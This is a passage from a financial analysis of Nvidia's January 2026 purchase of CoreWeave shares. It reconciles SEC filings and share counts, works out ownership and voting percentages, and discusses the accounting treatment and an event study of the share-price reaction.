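The March and May prices are closing prices from Stoculator. The June price comes from the SEC's *Statement of Changes in Beneficial Ownership* (2026), in which a CoreWeave insider reported selling three shares to cover a tax bill. The November price comes from EODHD's *CoreWeave, Inc. Class A Common Stock (CRWV NASDAQ) stock market data APIs* (2026), and the December price comes from TMTPost's *CoreWeave拟以每股60美元组合价格发行股票及认股权证，计划募资约30亿美元*.

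These swings show why a buyer would want a discount on shares it cannot freely resell. In early May Nvidia had a gain of more than $1.1 billion on the January shares, but unless CoreWeave had registered them, Nvidia could not have sold them on Nasdaq until the six-month waiting period ended on 23 July. An investor who bought shares on the exchange in January could have sold them at any time.

Neither the rise to $138 nor the later fall shows that $87.20 was the wrong price in January, because Nvidia and CoreWeave could not know those later prices when they signed. Part of the fall had little to do with CoreWeave itself. The shares lost 12.23% on 4 December alone, and EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026) reports large losses the same day at Arm and Oracle.

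Linck, Hertzel and colleagues found in *Long-Run Performance Following Private Placements of Equity* that share prices tend to rise when a company announces a private placement and then do poorly. They conclude that investors are too optimistic about companies that issue shares, whether publicly or privately. If so, the jump in CoreWeave's share price after the January announcement is weak evidence that Nvidia got a bargain.

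On 7 December 2026 CoreWeave announced another large sale to Jane Street, which is to pay $3 billion for 7 million shares and 43 million pre-funded warrants, at $60 each. That is about 10% above Thursday's price. Stanciuc describes it as a 25% premium to Friday's close, which came after the 12% fall. Each $60 also buys an ordinary warrant, which lets Jane Street buy one more share at $95 until December 2031.

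For each share, Jane Street is therefore paying about $12 more than the market price and getting a five-year warrant in return for the extra money. Black–Scholes, the standard formula for pricing options, values the warrant at about $12 if CoreWeave's annual volatility is 46% and the interest rate is 4%. CoreWeave's daily closing prices from March to June, as listed by Stoculator, imply a volatility of more than 80%, which would make the warrant worth much more. Jane Street therefore probably got a discount again, even though the stated price is above the market price.

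Investors did not treat the $60 as a sign that the shares were worth more. dpa-AFX's *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026) reports that the shares fell another 5.5% in early trading that Monday, to $45.31, which is 48% below what Nvidia paid in January.

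## Checking whether 47.2 million shares is the holding before or after the purchase

The 47,213,353 shares in Nvidia's Schedule 13G/A are its holding after the purchase, up from 24,277,573 before. The filing date and the difference between the two holdings both lead to this conclusion.

Nvidia gave 23 January 2026 as the date of the event that required the filing, and CoreWeave reported completing the sale on that day. In its proxy statement, CoreWeave also describes the 47.2 million shares as Nvidia's ownership "as of January 23, 2026". The date alone leaves a small doubt, because Nvidia could in theory have counted its shares before the sale closed that day.

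The 47,213,353 shares are Nvidia's holding after the purchase. Subtracting the 22,935,780 new shares leaves 24,277,573, exactly the number of CoreWeave shares in Nvidia's Form 13F for 31 December 2025, according to 13Foresight's *NVIDIA CORP CRWV COREWEAVE INC*, a page of data taken from those forms. If 47.2 million were the holding before the purchase, Nvidia would have had to buy exactly 22,935,780 shares elsewhere in the first three weeks of January, and then the same number again from CoreWeave.

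The exact match also means that Nvidia made no other trades in CoreWeave shares between 31 December and 23 January, or that its other trades canceled out. The purchase increased its holding by 94%, so Reuters correctly reported that Nvidia was "nearly doubling" its stake.

### How Nvidia built the earlier holding

Nvidia first invested in April 2023, when CoreWeave was still private. It joined a $221 million funding round led by Magnetar, according to Latham & Watkins (2023), the law firm that represented Nvidia. Nvidia put in $100 million, according to *How CoreWeave Stock Became a $2 Billion Win for Nvidia* (Lin, 2025). It received 17.9 million preferred shares at $5.58 each, which converted into the same number of common shares when CoreWeave went public.

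Nvidia bought more shares in the public offering. CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, dated 27 March 2025, offered 37.5 million Class A shares at $40 each. Nvidia bought 6.25 million of them for $250 million, a sixth of the offering. The underwriters expected to deliver the shares on or about 31 March, which is also the event date on Nvidia's *Schedule 13G* (2025). That schedule reports a holding of 24,182,460 shares.

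These figures agree. Subtracting 6.25 million from 24,182,460 leaves 17,932,460, which matches Lin's 17.9 million. It also matches Barchart, which puts Nvidia's holding at the time of the prospectus at 17.9 million shares, or about 5%. At $5.58 each, 17,932,460 shares would have cost $100.1 million.

By 30 June 2025 Nvidia had another 95,113 shares, an increase of 0.4%, according to HoldingsIntel. They were worth roughly $16 million at the time, and their origin is unexplained. CoreWeave bought the software company Weights & Biases in May 2025 and paid partly in shares, so Nvidia could have received some if it owned part of that company. The timing fits but isn't enough to establish this, and Nvidia could just as well have bought the shares on the exchange. Their origin doesn't affect the January calculation, because Nvidia's count already included them for the three quarters before the purchase.

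The table lists each count by the date it applies to. The filing dates of the Forms 13F come from Blarkad's *NVIDIA CORP*.

| Date of the count | Nvidia's CoreWeave shares | Change | Document | Filed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the offering, March 2025 | 17.9 million | | Prospectus | March 2025 |
| 31 March 2025 | 24,182,460 | +6.25 million | Schedule 13G | 15 May 2025 |
| 30 June 2025 | 24,277,573 | +95,113 | Form 13F | 14 August 2025 |
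| 30 September 2025 | 24,277,573 | None | Form 13F | 14 November 2025 |
| 31 December 2025 | 24,277,573 | None | Form 13F | 17 February 2026 |
| 23 January 2026 | 47,213,353 | +22,935,780 | Schedule 13G/A | 26 January 2026 |
| 31 March 2026 | 47.2 million | None apparent | Form 13F | 15 May 2026 |

In January Nvidia nearly doubled its number of CoreWeave shares but spent almost six times as much as it had on all the earlier ones. The earlier shares cost $350 million, or about $14.50 each, excluding 95,113 shares whose cost is unknown. TechSpot puts the total cost after January at about $2.35 billion, which is close to $50 a share.

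The two schedules were also filed under different rules, which is consistent with a large purchase between them. In May 2025 Nvidia used Rule 13d-1(d), which is for holders who did not pass 5% through recent buying, typically because they owned their shares before the company was listed. It did not have to certify that it was a passive investor. Investors generally cannot use that rule after buying more than 2% of a class within twelve months. In January 2026 Nvidia used Rule 13d-1(c), which is for passive investors who passed 5% by buying shares, and included that certification.

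### How readers get the count wrong

The figure of 47.2 million shares is the holding after the purchase, since Nvidia's Form 13F shows it for 31 March 2026, more than two months later. Adding the new shares to it would count them twice and give 70.1 million.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's Hidden Portfolio Just Doubled Down on CoreWeave Stock* (2026) makes a subtler mistake by counting one purchase as two. It dates the $2 billion investment to the fourth quarter of 2025, gives its size as 24.2 million shares, and treats the increase to 47.2 million in the May 2026 Form 13F as a further purchase. But Nvidia already held 24.2 million shares in March 2025, and the increase in the May filing came from the January purchase.

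Two calculations show the error. Dividing $2 billion by 24.2 million gives about $82.60 a share, not $87.20. And if Nvidia had added 24.2 million shares to the 24.3 million it already owned, it would have held more than 48 million before the supposed second purchase, which is more than it reported afterward. The wrong quarter may come from Nvidia's fiscal calendar. The purchase fell in Nvidia's fiscal fourth quarter, which ended on 25 January 2026, but not in the fourth quarter of calendar 2025.

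HoldingsIntel's page can mislead in the opposite direction. It lists 24.3 million as Nvidia's "Current Shares", with a note that the figure is for the fourth quarter of 2025. That figure had already been out of date for 25 days when the underlying form reached the SEC.

A change in the value of the holding also doesn't mean that Nvidia bought or sold shares. HoldingsIntel values Nvidia's CoreWeave shares at $4 billion at the end of June 2025 and $1.7 billion at the end of December. Nvidia held the same number of shares on both dates, so the fall came entirely from the share price.

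Nvidia's quarterly share counts were flat through the second half of 2025, while CoreWeave's share price was falling, and jumped with a single purchase in January 2026, when the shares were well above their December level. Comparing only the June 2025 and June 2026 forms can also mislead, because the price fell and the holding grew between those dates, which might suggest that Nvidia kept buying as the shares got cheaper.

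### The holding since January

On 31 March 2026, Nvidia's CoreWeave shares were worth about $3.66 billion, or 19.9% of the US-listed portfolio it reports on Form 13F. By 30 June they were worth $4.70 billion, according to TechSpot, but made up only 7.4% of the portfolio, because other holdings had grown much faster and the portfolio now included a $21 billion stake in SpaceX.

The June value is consistent with an unchanged holding. Dividing it by 47.2 million shares gives a price of $99.55, about 4% above the $95.69 at which a CoreWeave insider sold three shares around that date. CoreWeave's price often moves that much in a day. This calculation could miss a small trade, but a sale of, say, 10 million shares would have left a much lower value.

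Nvidia filed its latest Form 13F on 16 November 2026, listing its holdings as of 30 September. EconoTimes' *Nvidia's Filing Shows 7.7 Million More SpaceX Shares* (2026) reports the share counts for SpaceX and Intel from that form but none for CoreWeave. Readers who need the most recent CoreWeave figure can look up its entry in the form.

That entry matters more than the earlier ones because the six-month waiting period under Rule 144 ended on 23 July, making the September quarter the first in which Nvidia could have used that rule to sell the January shares on Nasdaq. Nvidia was also willing to sell some of its holdings in those three months, when its Intel count fell by 53.7 million shares, or a quarter. The 47.2 million figure is therefore well supported up to the end of June 2026, but it would be unsafe to assume it for later dates without checking.

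A very large sale should become public before the next Form 13F. Once a passive holder has passed 10% of a class, it must amend its Schedule 13G within two business days if its holding changes by more than 5% of the class (about 22 million shares for CoreWeave). Smaller sales can go undisclosed until after the quarter ends.

If Nvidia still held all 47.2 million shares on 4 December 2026, they were worth $2.26 billion at that day's closing price of $47.94, slightly less than the $2.35 billion it paid for them. The older shares were worth about $800 million more than they cost, but the January shares had lost about $900 million.

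### The purchase in Nvidia's accounts

Nvidia's fiscal year 2026 ended on 25 January 2026. The sale closed two days earlier, so the purchase belongs in fiscal 2026, even though the companies announced it the day after the year ended.

This affects which totals include the $2 billion. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026) reports that Nvidia bought $40.6 billion of marketable securities in fiscal 2026. The CoreWeave purchase should be in that figure and would make up about 5% of it. Nvidia's marketable securities also include government and corporate bonds, so the figure is a poor measure of its investment in other companies.

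*Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) covers 26 January to 25 October 2026. The $58.1 billion total, which Nvidia's critics have since discussed, does not include the CoreWeave purchase. A reader who dates the purchase by its announcement would wrongly include it.

Nvidia records listed shares at their market price, not at what it paid for them. In Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), these shares total $17.7 billion on 25 January, up from $381 million a year earlier. The notes on these investments give totals without naming CoreWeave. Nvidia's *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* mentions only "investments in publicly-held equity securities" whose value may fluctuate.

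At $92.98, the closing price on the last trading day of Nvidia's fiscal year, 47.2 million CoreWeave shares were worth $4.39 billion, about a quarter of the value of all the listed shares Nvidia held. Nvidia classified all its listed shares at that date as "Level 1", meaning that it valued them at quoted market prices, so it seems not to have marked down the January shares for the limits on reselling them. It would therefore have booked its $133 million discount on those shares as a gain within two days of buying them.

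After the purchase, changes in CoreWeave's share price affected Nvidia's profits about twice as much as before. According to Nvidia's first-quarter report, the company includes unrealized gains and losses on listed shares in "other income (expense), net", so a price change affects its reported profit even if it sells nothing. On 47.2 million shares, a $10 change in CoreWeave's share price raises or lowers Nvidia's pre-tax profit by about $472 million. That is less than 1% of the $69.9 billion Nvidia earned before tax in the quarter to 26 April 2026.

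If Nvidia had significant influence over CoreWeave, it would have to use the equity method instead, reporting its share of CoreWeave's profits or losses each quarter and ignoring movements in the share price. Accountants usually presume significant influence when an investor holds at least 20% of the votes, and Nvidia is far below that. The annual report also describes Nvidia's equity-method investments as "not material", so they probably don't include a $4.4 billion holding.

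The report also seems to show the 2023 investment. In the quarter to April 2025, Nvidia moved an $848 million holding from its private investments to its listed ones after the shares in it began trading. This was probably CoreWeave, which went public that quarter. If so, Nvidia was valuing its original $100 million investment at more than eight times its cost. Spread over 17.9 million shares, $848 million comes to about $47.30 each, which is above the $40 that investors paid in the public offering. Companies can revalue a private holding when someone else buys similar shares at a new price.

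### Evidence that Nvidia could not freely sell the January shares

CoreWeave's filings do not settle whether the purchase agreement contains a lock-up, but Nvidia's accounts also offer some evidence on this. Nvidia describes $10.5 billion of its $17.7 billion in listed shares as subject to "short-term lock-up restrictions" and $4.8 billion as locked up through December 2027. If these amounts do not overlap, Nvidia was free to sell only about $2.4 billion.

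The whole CoreWeave holding was worth $4.4 billion, so at least $2 billion of it must have been under some restriction. The older CoreWeave shares were worth $2.3 billion, which would almost exactly match the unrestricted part. The same calculation works three months later, though the last two rows of the table's April column are approximate because the column uses CoreWeave's closing price of $118.69 on 15 April.

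| Billions of dollars | 25 January 2026 | 26 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All listed holdings | 17.7 | 39.1 |
| Under short-term lock-up | 10.5 | 27.4 |
| Locked up through December 2027 | 4.8 | 8.9 |
| Remainder, free to sell | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Nvidia's 24.3 million older CoreWeave shares | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| All 47.2 million CoreWeave shares | 4.4 | 5.6 |

The calculation assumes the two locked-up amounts are separate. Nvidia's wording supports this, since a restriction lasting until December 2027 would hardly be called short-term, and the close fit on both dates makes it more likely. If the smaller amount were part of the larger one, Nvidia would have had $7.2 billion of unrestricted shares in January, which could have included its entire CoreWeave holding.

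The kind of restriction is less clear. "Lock-up" normally means a contractual promise, which would suggest a term that neither company has disclosed. But Nvidia may be using the word loosely to include the six-month wait under Rule 144, which applied to the January shares on both dates.

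## Turning the share count into a percentage of ownership and votes

Reports put Nvidia's stake in CoreWeave at anywhere from 6.3% to almost 13%, but it has only about 3% of the votes. Most of these figures are correct for what they measure. They differ because some count Nvidia's shares before the January purchase and others after it, and because some are percentages of Class A shares and others of all shares or all votes.

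| Figure | Nvidia's shares | Divided by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 24,182,460 | About 345 million Class A shares | 31 March 2025 |
| 6.3% | 24,277,573 | About 385 million Class A shares | Before the purchase |
| 11.5% | 47,213,353 | About 410 million Class A shares | 23 January 2026 |
| 11.3% | 47,213,353 | 419,028,081 Class A shares | 31 January 2026 |
| 9.0% | 47,213,353 | 525,688,133 shares of both classes | 31 January 2026 |
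| 3.2% | 47,213,353 | 1,485,628,601 votes | 31 January 2026 |
| 10.66% | 47,213,353 | 442,969,348 Class A shares | 15 April 2026 |

The three approximate totals come from dividing Nvidia's shares by the reported percentage. The others come from CoreWeave's own share counts.

### The figures from before the purchase

The 7% comes from Nvidia's first Schedule 13G. Next to it, PortfolioSavvy lists 345,463,714 shares outstanding, but that figure is 24,182,460 divided by 7%, not an independent count. Nvidia may have rounded the percentage, so the true total could have been a few million higher or lower.

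Sophia put Nvidia's stake just before the January purchase at 6.3%, or 24.3 million shares, without saying which share total the percentage was based on. It must be the Class A shares alone, because 24.3 million was only 4.8% of the about 502 million shares of both classes that CoreWeave had at the end of 2025.

Nvidia's percentage fell from 7% to 6.3% even though it gained 95,113 shares, because the number of Class A shares grew by about 40 million over the same period.

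### Where the 11.5% comes from

Nvidia reported 11.5% in its January Schedule 13G/A, also without giving the total number of Class A shares. Dividing 47,213,353 by 11.5% gives a total of 410.6 million. Because the percentage is rounded, the total was between 408.8 million and 412.3 million.

SEC rules let a shareholder take the number of shares outstanding from the company's latest quarterly or annual report and any later current report, unless the shareholder has reason to think the number is wrong. On 26 January, those were CoreWeave's report for the third quarter of 2025 and the Form 8-K on the sale. Nvidia probably took the Class A count from the cover of the quarterly report and added its 22,935,780 new shares.

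If so, the count on that cover should be between 385.8 million and 389.4 million. The 6.3% figure implies a count between 382.3 million and 388.4 million. A single count of 386 to 388 million would explain both percentages, which a reader can check on the cover. Jander's *NVIDIA Tops CoreWeave Stake with $2 Billion* describes the stake as rising from 6.3% to 11.5%, which is a fair comparison if both figures start from that count.

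The 11.5% was slightly too high on the day Nvidia reported it. CoreWeave had 419,028,081 Class A shares on 31 January. Excluding the shares it had just sold to Nvidia, it had 396.1 million, which is 8 to 10 million more than the older count. Nvidia's true percentage was therefore about 11.3%, but CoreWeave didn't publish the newer count until March.

### Figures of 12% and 13%

A figure of about 12% could be 11.5% rounded up. It could also come from an easy mistake, dividing Nvidia's holding after the purchase by the total number of shares before it. That gives 12.2% (47.2 million divided by 387 million), but it includes the January shares in Nvidia's holding and omits them from the total.

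Fortune (2026) reported in August that Nvidia owned "close to 13%" of CoreWeave, which is almost certainly wrong. Based on the Class A count at the end of April, 13% would be 58.2 million shares, 11 million more than Nvidia's last known holding of 47.2 million. At the end of June, 58.2 million shares would have been worth about $5.8 billion, but Nvidia's holding was worth $4.7 billion. The 13% figure more likely came from an outdated share count, since 47.2 million shares would be 13% of 363 million, a level that the Class A count passed during 2025.

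### Why the percentage changes when the holding does not

CoreWeave's share counts since the purchase show that the company is issuing new shares and that holders of Class B shares are converting them into Class A shares.

| | 31 January 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class A shares | 419,028,081 | 442,969,348 | 447,573,939 |
| Class B shares | 106,660,052 | 99,997,704 | 97,996,407 |
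| Nvidia's part of Class A | 11.27% | 10.66% | 10.55% |
| Nvidia's part of all shares | 8.98% | 8.70% | 8.65% |
| Nvidia's part of the votes | 3.18% | 3.27% | 3.31% |

The April counts come from CoreWeave's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026) and the cover of its first-quarter report (2026). All the percentages assume that Nvidia still held 47,213,353 shares.

Between 31 January and 15 April the number of Class A shares rose by 23.9 million. Jane Street's purchase accounts for 9.2 million of these. Class B shares fell by 6.7 million, probably because about that many became Class A shares. The remaining 8 million or so were new shares from other sources, such as employee share awards and an old option under which Magnetar bought $15 million of shares at $40 each in March.

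New shares reduce Nvidia's percentage of Class A shares, of all shares and of votes. Converting a ten-vote share into a one-vote Class A share lowers Nvidia's percentage of Class A shares, leaves its percentage of all shares unchanged, and raises its percentage of votes because the total number of votes falls by nine. Between January and mid-April, CoreWeave's share count rose by 17 million but its total votes fell by 43 million, so Nvidia's ownership percentage fell while its voting percentage rose.

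If all the Class B shares outstanding on 30 April had converted to Class A, Nvidia would have had 8.65% of the votes instead of 3.31%, without buying more shares. The last Class B shares are due to convert by the end of May 2032. In the meantime, the founders can gain votes too. At the end of March they had options on 7.2 million Class A shares, which they could exchange for Class B shares after exercising the options. If they exercised all the options and exchanged all the shares, they would add 72 million votes and reduce Nvidia's share of the votes to about 3.1%.

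Jane Street's December 2026 purchase will lower Nvidia's ownership percentage again. Adding Jane Street's 7 million shares to the April count lowers Nvidia's stake to 10.4% of Class A. The stake falls to 9.5% once Jane Street has also exercised its 43 million pre-funded warrants, and to 8.6% if it buys another 50 million shares with its ordinary warrants. CoreWeave has probably issued other shares since April, so these percentages are upper limits if Nvidia still holds the same number of shares.

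### What Nvidia's votes can decide

On ordinary matters the Class A and Class B shares vote together, and the founders can outvote everybody else. CoreWeave listed these holders in April 2026:

| Holder | Part of Class A | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Intrator, chief executive and co-founder | 1.19% | 38.70% |
| Brian Venturo, co-founder | Under 1% | 20.30% |
| Brannin McBee, co-founder | Under 1% | 14.59% |
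| Magnetar | 17.07% | 5.34% |
| Nvidia | 10.66% | 3.27% |
| Jane Street | 6.53% | 2.00% |

The founders' percentages include shares they could obtain within 60 days by exercising options, and Magnetar's include shares it could obtain with warrants. Without the options, Intrator had 37.7% of the votes, Venturo 18.0% and McBee 14.1%, so Intrator and either of the other two had a majority. The Class A shares together carried 30.7% of the votes, so Nvidia could not have outvoted the founders even with the support of every outside shareholder.

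Reuters described Nvidia as CoreWeave's second-largest investor after the purchase. That is right for Class A shares, since only Magnetar held more of them. But Intrator held 61.5 million shares across both classes, including options, so Nvidia ranked third by number of shares, and it ranked fifth by votes.

Nvidia also cannot win even one board seat with its votes. CoreWeave does not allow cumulative voting, in which a shareholder can put all its votes for several seats behind one candidate. Directors serve staggered three-year terms, and only Intrator's seat was up for election at the June 2026 meeting.

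Nvidia would have a larger share of the vote in two unusual situations. Delaware law, which governs CoreWeave, gives a class of shares a separate vote on changes to the company's charter that would harm that class's rights. Nvidia would have about 10.7% of such a vote, and it and Magnetar together would have roughly a quarter. If a deal between CoreWeave and its founders needed approval from shareholders with no personal interest in it, the founders' votes would not count, and Nvidia would have close to 11% of the rest. Neither percentage is enough to block a proposal alone, though either could matter in a close vote.

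Nvidia's percentage of the Class A shares also affects what it has to disclose. Under Section 16 of the Securities Exchange Act, a holder of more than 10% of a listed class is treated as an insider and generally has to report trades within two business days. The exemption for certain financial institutions doesn't apply to Nvidia. Even a sale too small to require an amended Schedule 13G should therefore become public quickly, as long as Nvidia stays above 10%. CoreWeave's April ownership table cites insider reports for Magnetar's recent trades but none for Nvidia, which is modest evidence that Nvidia had not traded since January. If Jane Street exercises its pre-funded warrants and Nvidia falls below 10%, these reports will stop.

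### The certificate that Nvidia does not seek control

Anyone who acquires more than 5% of a class of listed shares must normally file a Schedule 13D, which covers the buyer's plans, the source of its money and its contracts concerning the shares. Rule 13d-1 lets some buyers file the shorter Schedule 13G instead, and they tick a box on the form to show which paragraph of the rule they rely on.

In 2025 Nvidia relied on paragraph (d), which generally allows purchases of no more than 2% of the class within twelve months. The 6.25 million shares it bought in CoreWeave's public offering were about 1.8% of the class. Paragraph (d) also gives holders 45 days after the end of the quarter to file, and Nvidia filed on the 45th day, 15 May.

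The January purchase came to about 5.6% of the class, so Nvidia could no longer use the 2% exemption. It had to file a Schedule 13D or qualify under paragraph (c), which is for passive investors with less than 20%. The move from (d) to (c) therefore reflects the size of the purchase and is not evidence that Nvidia's intentions changed.

Paragraph (c) did add a requirement for Nvidia to provide a signed certificate. Rebecca Peters, a deputy general counsel at Nvidia, certified "to the best of my knowledge and belief" that Nvidia did not acquire the shares, and does not hold them, for the purpose or with the effect of changing or influencing control of CoreWeave. The certificate has some weight because Nvidia would face legal consequences if it were false. But it is Nvidia's own statement, and the SEC does not approve it before publication.

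As a passive investor, Nvidia can vote and talk to CoreWeave's managers, but pressing them to sell the company or replace directors would put that status at risk. If Nvidia decided to stop being a passive investor, it would have to file a Schedule 13D within five business days, and it could not vote its shares or buy more until ten days after filing.

In a Schedule 13D, Nvidia would have had to describe any contracts concerning its CoreWeave shares, including any lock-up or standstill. The shorter Schedule 13G/A that it filed doesn't require this, so the absence of these terms from the filing is no evidence that they don't exist.

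### Influence through supply

Jander argues that the January agreement "puts CoreWeave in NVIDIA's power" because of chip supply rather than voting rights. CoreWeave already depended on Nvidia for all its GPUs, and it now plans to build several more gigawatts of data centers around Nvidia equipment. When chips are scarce, Nvidia could favor other customers even if it owned no CoreWeave shares.

The SEC defines control as the power to direct a company's management and policies, "whether through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". Nvidia's 3% of the votes therefore does not settle whether it controls CoreWeave. Its certificate does not settle this either, because the certificate covers the purpose and effect of the shares, not Nvidia's position as a supplier.

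The main reply is that CoreWeave depended on Nvidia long before January and would probably still depend on it if Nvidia sold all its CoreWeave shares. Much of the pressure to buy from Nvidia comes from customers, whose contracts specify Nvidia chips. In August 2026 Intrator told investors that prices for access to Nvidia's Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips were "setting new highs", according to Fortune.

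Nvidia also has reason not to use its power harshly, because it wants cloud companies that buy many of its chips and, unlike Amazon and Google, do not design competing ones. The founders decide who sits on CoreWeave's board and whether it merges with another company, and Nvidia's role as chip supplier gives it no say in either.

Nvidia has much less leverage as a customer. It paid CoreWeave $326 million in 2025, about 6% of CoreWeave's revenue. In the first quarter of 2026 it paid $59.6 million, while Jane Street paid $220.6 million.

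Nvidia's money may give it more influence over CoreWeave than its votes do. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, called specialized AI cloud companies "increasingly important" but added that Nvidia would take "a very strong look" at which customers it helps to finance. CoreWeave's shares rose 9% in after-hours trading, as MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's stock pops* (2026) reports, and those of two similar companies, Iren and Nebius, rose 10% and 11%. Investors evidently care a great deal about Nvidia's support for these companies, though Kress's remarks explain only part of the rise because Nvidia published its quarterly results the same evening.

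Jander is right that Nvidia has more influence over CoreWeave than its votes alone provide, but "power" is too strong a word for what the January agreement added. Jander treats the data center plans as a commitment, but the companies announced them as intentions. Nvidia gained a few more votes from the purchase. The framework also gave CoreWeave a reason to stay on good terms with Nvidia, which might help it pay for sites.

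CoreWeave's choice of central processors will be a better test of Nvidia's influence than its choice of GPUs, because it has few alternatives for GPUs. It already uses central processors from AMD and Intel, and under the framework it intends to adopt Nvidia's Vera as well. If CoreWeave replaced AMD and Intel processors with Vera even where Vera was slower or more expensive for the work, that would be good evidence that Nvidia was influencing its decisions. If Vera were the better product, CoreWeave would have reason to buy it anyway.

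## Explaining the rise in CoreWeave's share price

CoreWeave's Class A shares rose 5.73% to close at $98.31 on Monday 26 January 2026, the day of the announcement, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Jan. 26* (2026). Reports of a 10%, 13% or 17% rise refer to prices earlier that day, before the shares lost more than half of their gain.

### What rose and when

| 26 January | Price | Change from Friday's close of $92.98 |
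|---|---|---|
| Before 9:30 a.m. | About $102 | Nearly 10% |
| 10:35 a.m. | $105.20 | 13.1% |
| Highest price of the day | About $109 | Up to 17% |
| Close, 4 p.m. | $98.31 | 5.7% |

The "nearly 10 per cent" rise that Sophia reported for Reuters was the premarket move. *Stock Market Update* (2026), a market report, gives both the 10:35 price and the gain in dollars, $12.22. Subtracting the gain from the price gives $92.98, which confirms the Friday close that MEXC published.

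The 17% figure comes from IFR's *Nvidia throws US$2bn lifeline to under-fire CoreWeave* (2026), an article in a capital markets magazine. The 10:35 price makes the figure plausible but does not confirm it. Tuesday's close was also 17% above Friday's, so other sources that give the figure may be describing a different day.

Fintool's *NVIDIA Invests $2 Billion in CoreWeave to Accelerate AI Factory Buildout* (2026) puts Monday's rise at "roughly 10%", but gives closing prices of $91.79 for Friday and $92.98 for Monday, a rise of only 1.3%. Fintool almost certainly mistook Friday's trading for Monday's. CoreWeave closed at $92.98 on Friday, and the article's price for Nvidia, $187.68, is within a cent of Nvidia's Friday close. If this is right, $91.79 was CoreWeave's close on Thursday, and Nvidia's discount was 5.0% against that price. The 10% figure probably came from premarket reports.

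### What the cash alone would have done

The $2 billion by itself should have lowered the share price by about 0.3%, to $92.73, because Nvidia paid less than the market price. For the cash alone to lift the shares to $98.31, Nvidia would have had to pay about $215 a share.

At Monday's closing price, the 525 million shares outstanding after the sale were worth $51.6 billion. That was $2.9 billion more than the sum of Nvidia's $2 billion and the $46.7 billion that the older shares were worth on Friday. At Tuesday's close, the difference was $8.5 billion. Either investors expected the deal to bring benefits beyond the cash, or something else moved the shares.

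### Removing the market's own move

An event study estimates how much of a share's move is due to a piece of news. The researcher first picks the day on which investors learned the news, which here is Monday, even though the sale closed on Friday. The next step is to estimate from earlier trading how the share normally moves with the market:

Expected return = a + b × market return

The number b, called beta, is the percentage the share typically moves when the market moves 1%. The number a is the share's average return on a day when the market doesn't move. The "abnormal return" is the actual return minus the expected return, and the researcher compares it with the share's usual daily swings.

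The simplest version sets a to zero and b to one, so it subtracts the market's return from CoreWeave's. The table does this with three indexes, using closing figures from The Motley Fool and the afternoon edition of *Stock Market Update* (2026). The last row instead assumes that CoreWeave moves three times as much as the market.

| Benchmark | Expected return | CoreWeave's abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
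| S&P 500 | +0.5% | 5.2% |
| Nasdaq Composite | +0.4% | 5.3% |
| PHLX Semiconductor Index | −0.4% | 6.1% |
| S&P 500 with a beta of three | +1.5% | 4.2% |

The market therefore explains little of the rise. Chance is harder to rule out, because CoreWeave's shares often move this much. The standard deviation of their daily returns was 7.277% over the 287 trading days to 20 May 2026, according to TickerLeague's *CoreWeave (CRWV)*. An abnormal return of 5.2% is only 0.7 standard deviations. If the returns were normally distributed, a move at least that large in either direction would occur on nearly half of all days.

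Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce one as large less than 5% of the time. For CoreWeave's shares, a one-day move must be about 14% to meet that standard. The shares moved by more than that on 16 of the 287 days, and the gain on 26 January was not among the 20 largest.

TickerLeague's figure may overstate the noise because it includes the volatile days just after the public offering, such as 1 April 2025, when the shares rose 41.77%. A full event study would also use only trading days before the announcement. But CoreWeave's annualised volatility from March to June 2026 was more than 80%, or about 5% a day, which would still put the threshold at about 10%.

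The closing price alone doesn't rule out that the announcement had no effect. The 95% range for the effect is about −5% to +15% with the lower volatility figure, and −9% to +20% with TickerLeague's.

The premarket move is better evidence that the announcement mattered, because it came over a much shorter period. The announcement very probably caused that first jump of nearly 10%, since few other things could have lifted the shares so much just as the news came out, before the exchange had opened. It is much harder to tell how much of the effect lasted to the end of the day, let alone the week.

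### The days after the announcement

The shares rose another 10.73% on Tuesday, to $108.86, according to The Motley Fool's *Stock Market Today, Jan. 27* (2026). By Friday 30 January they had fallen back to $93.19, Digrin's month-end price. The table compares these moves with one standard deviation over the same number of trading days, based on TickerLeague's daily figure.

| Close | Price | Change since 23 January | One standard deviation |
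|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | $98.31 | +5.7% | 7.3% |
| 27 January | $108.86 | +17.1% | 10.3% |
| 30 January | $93.19 | +0.2% | 16.3% |
| 26 February | About $97.63 | +5.0% | 35% |
| 27 February | $79.56 | −14.4% | 36% |

The price for 26 February is a calculation from Digrin's month-end price and the 18.51% fall that TickerLeague lists for the next day.

The gain shown in this table depends heavily on the end date. The two-day gain is large and would be statistically significant if the daily standard deviation were 5%, but the gain over the whole week is practically zero. A longer window gives investors more time to digest the news, but it also includes more unrelated news. In the first week of February, for example, the shares fell 8.44% and 9.47% on successive days, then rose 20.50% on the third, ending almost where they had started.

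CoreWeave's shares lost 14.4% in the three days to 30 January. That is only slightly more than one standard deviation, so it does not prove that investors changed their minds about Nvidia's purchase. But anyone who cites the earlier rise as proof of the deal's value has to explain why they measure it on Monday or Tuesday and not on Friday.

CoreWeave's shares closed at $101.18 on 16 January and had fallen 8% by the 23rd, so Monday's close was still below the 16 January price. The fall also makes it unlikely that news of the deal had leaked and investors had bid up the price before the announcement.

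### Share prices after other private placements

CoreWeave's abnormal return is within the usual range for a private placement. Wruck (1989) found an average abnormal return of about 4.5% around the announcement, and Hertzel and Smith (1993) found about 1.7%. By contrast, share prices typically fall by about 3% after public offerings by listed companies.

These averages understate the benefit that investors saw in the placements, because selling shares at a discount pulls the price down. Researchers correct for this with a formula:

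Total gain = (abnormal return + α × discount) ÷ (1 − α)

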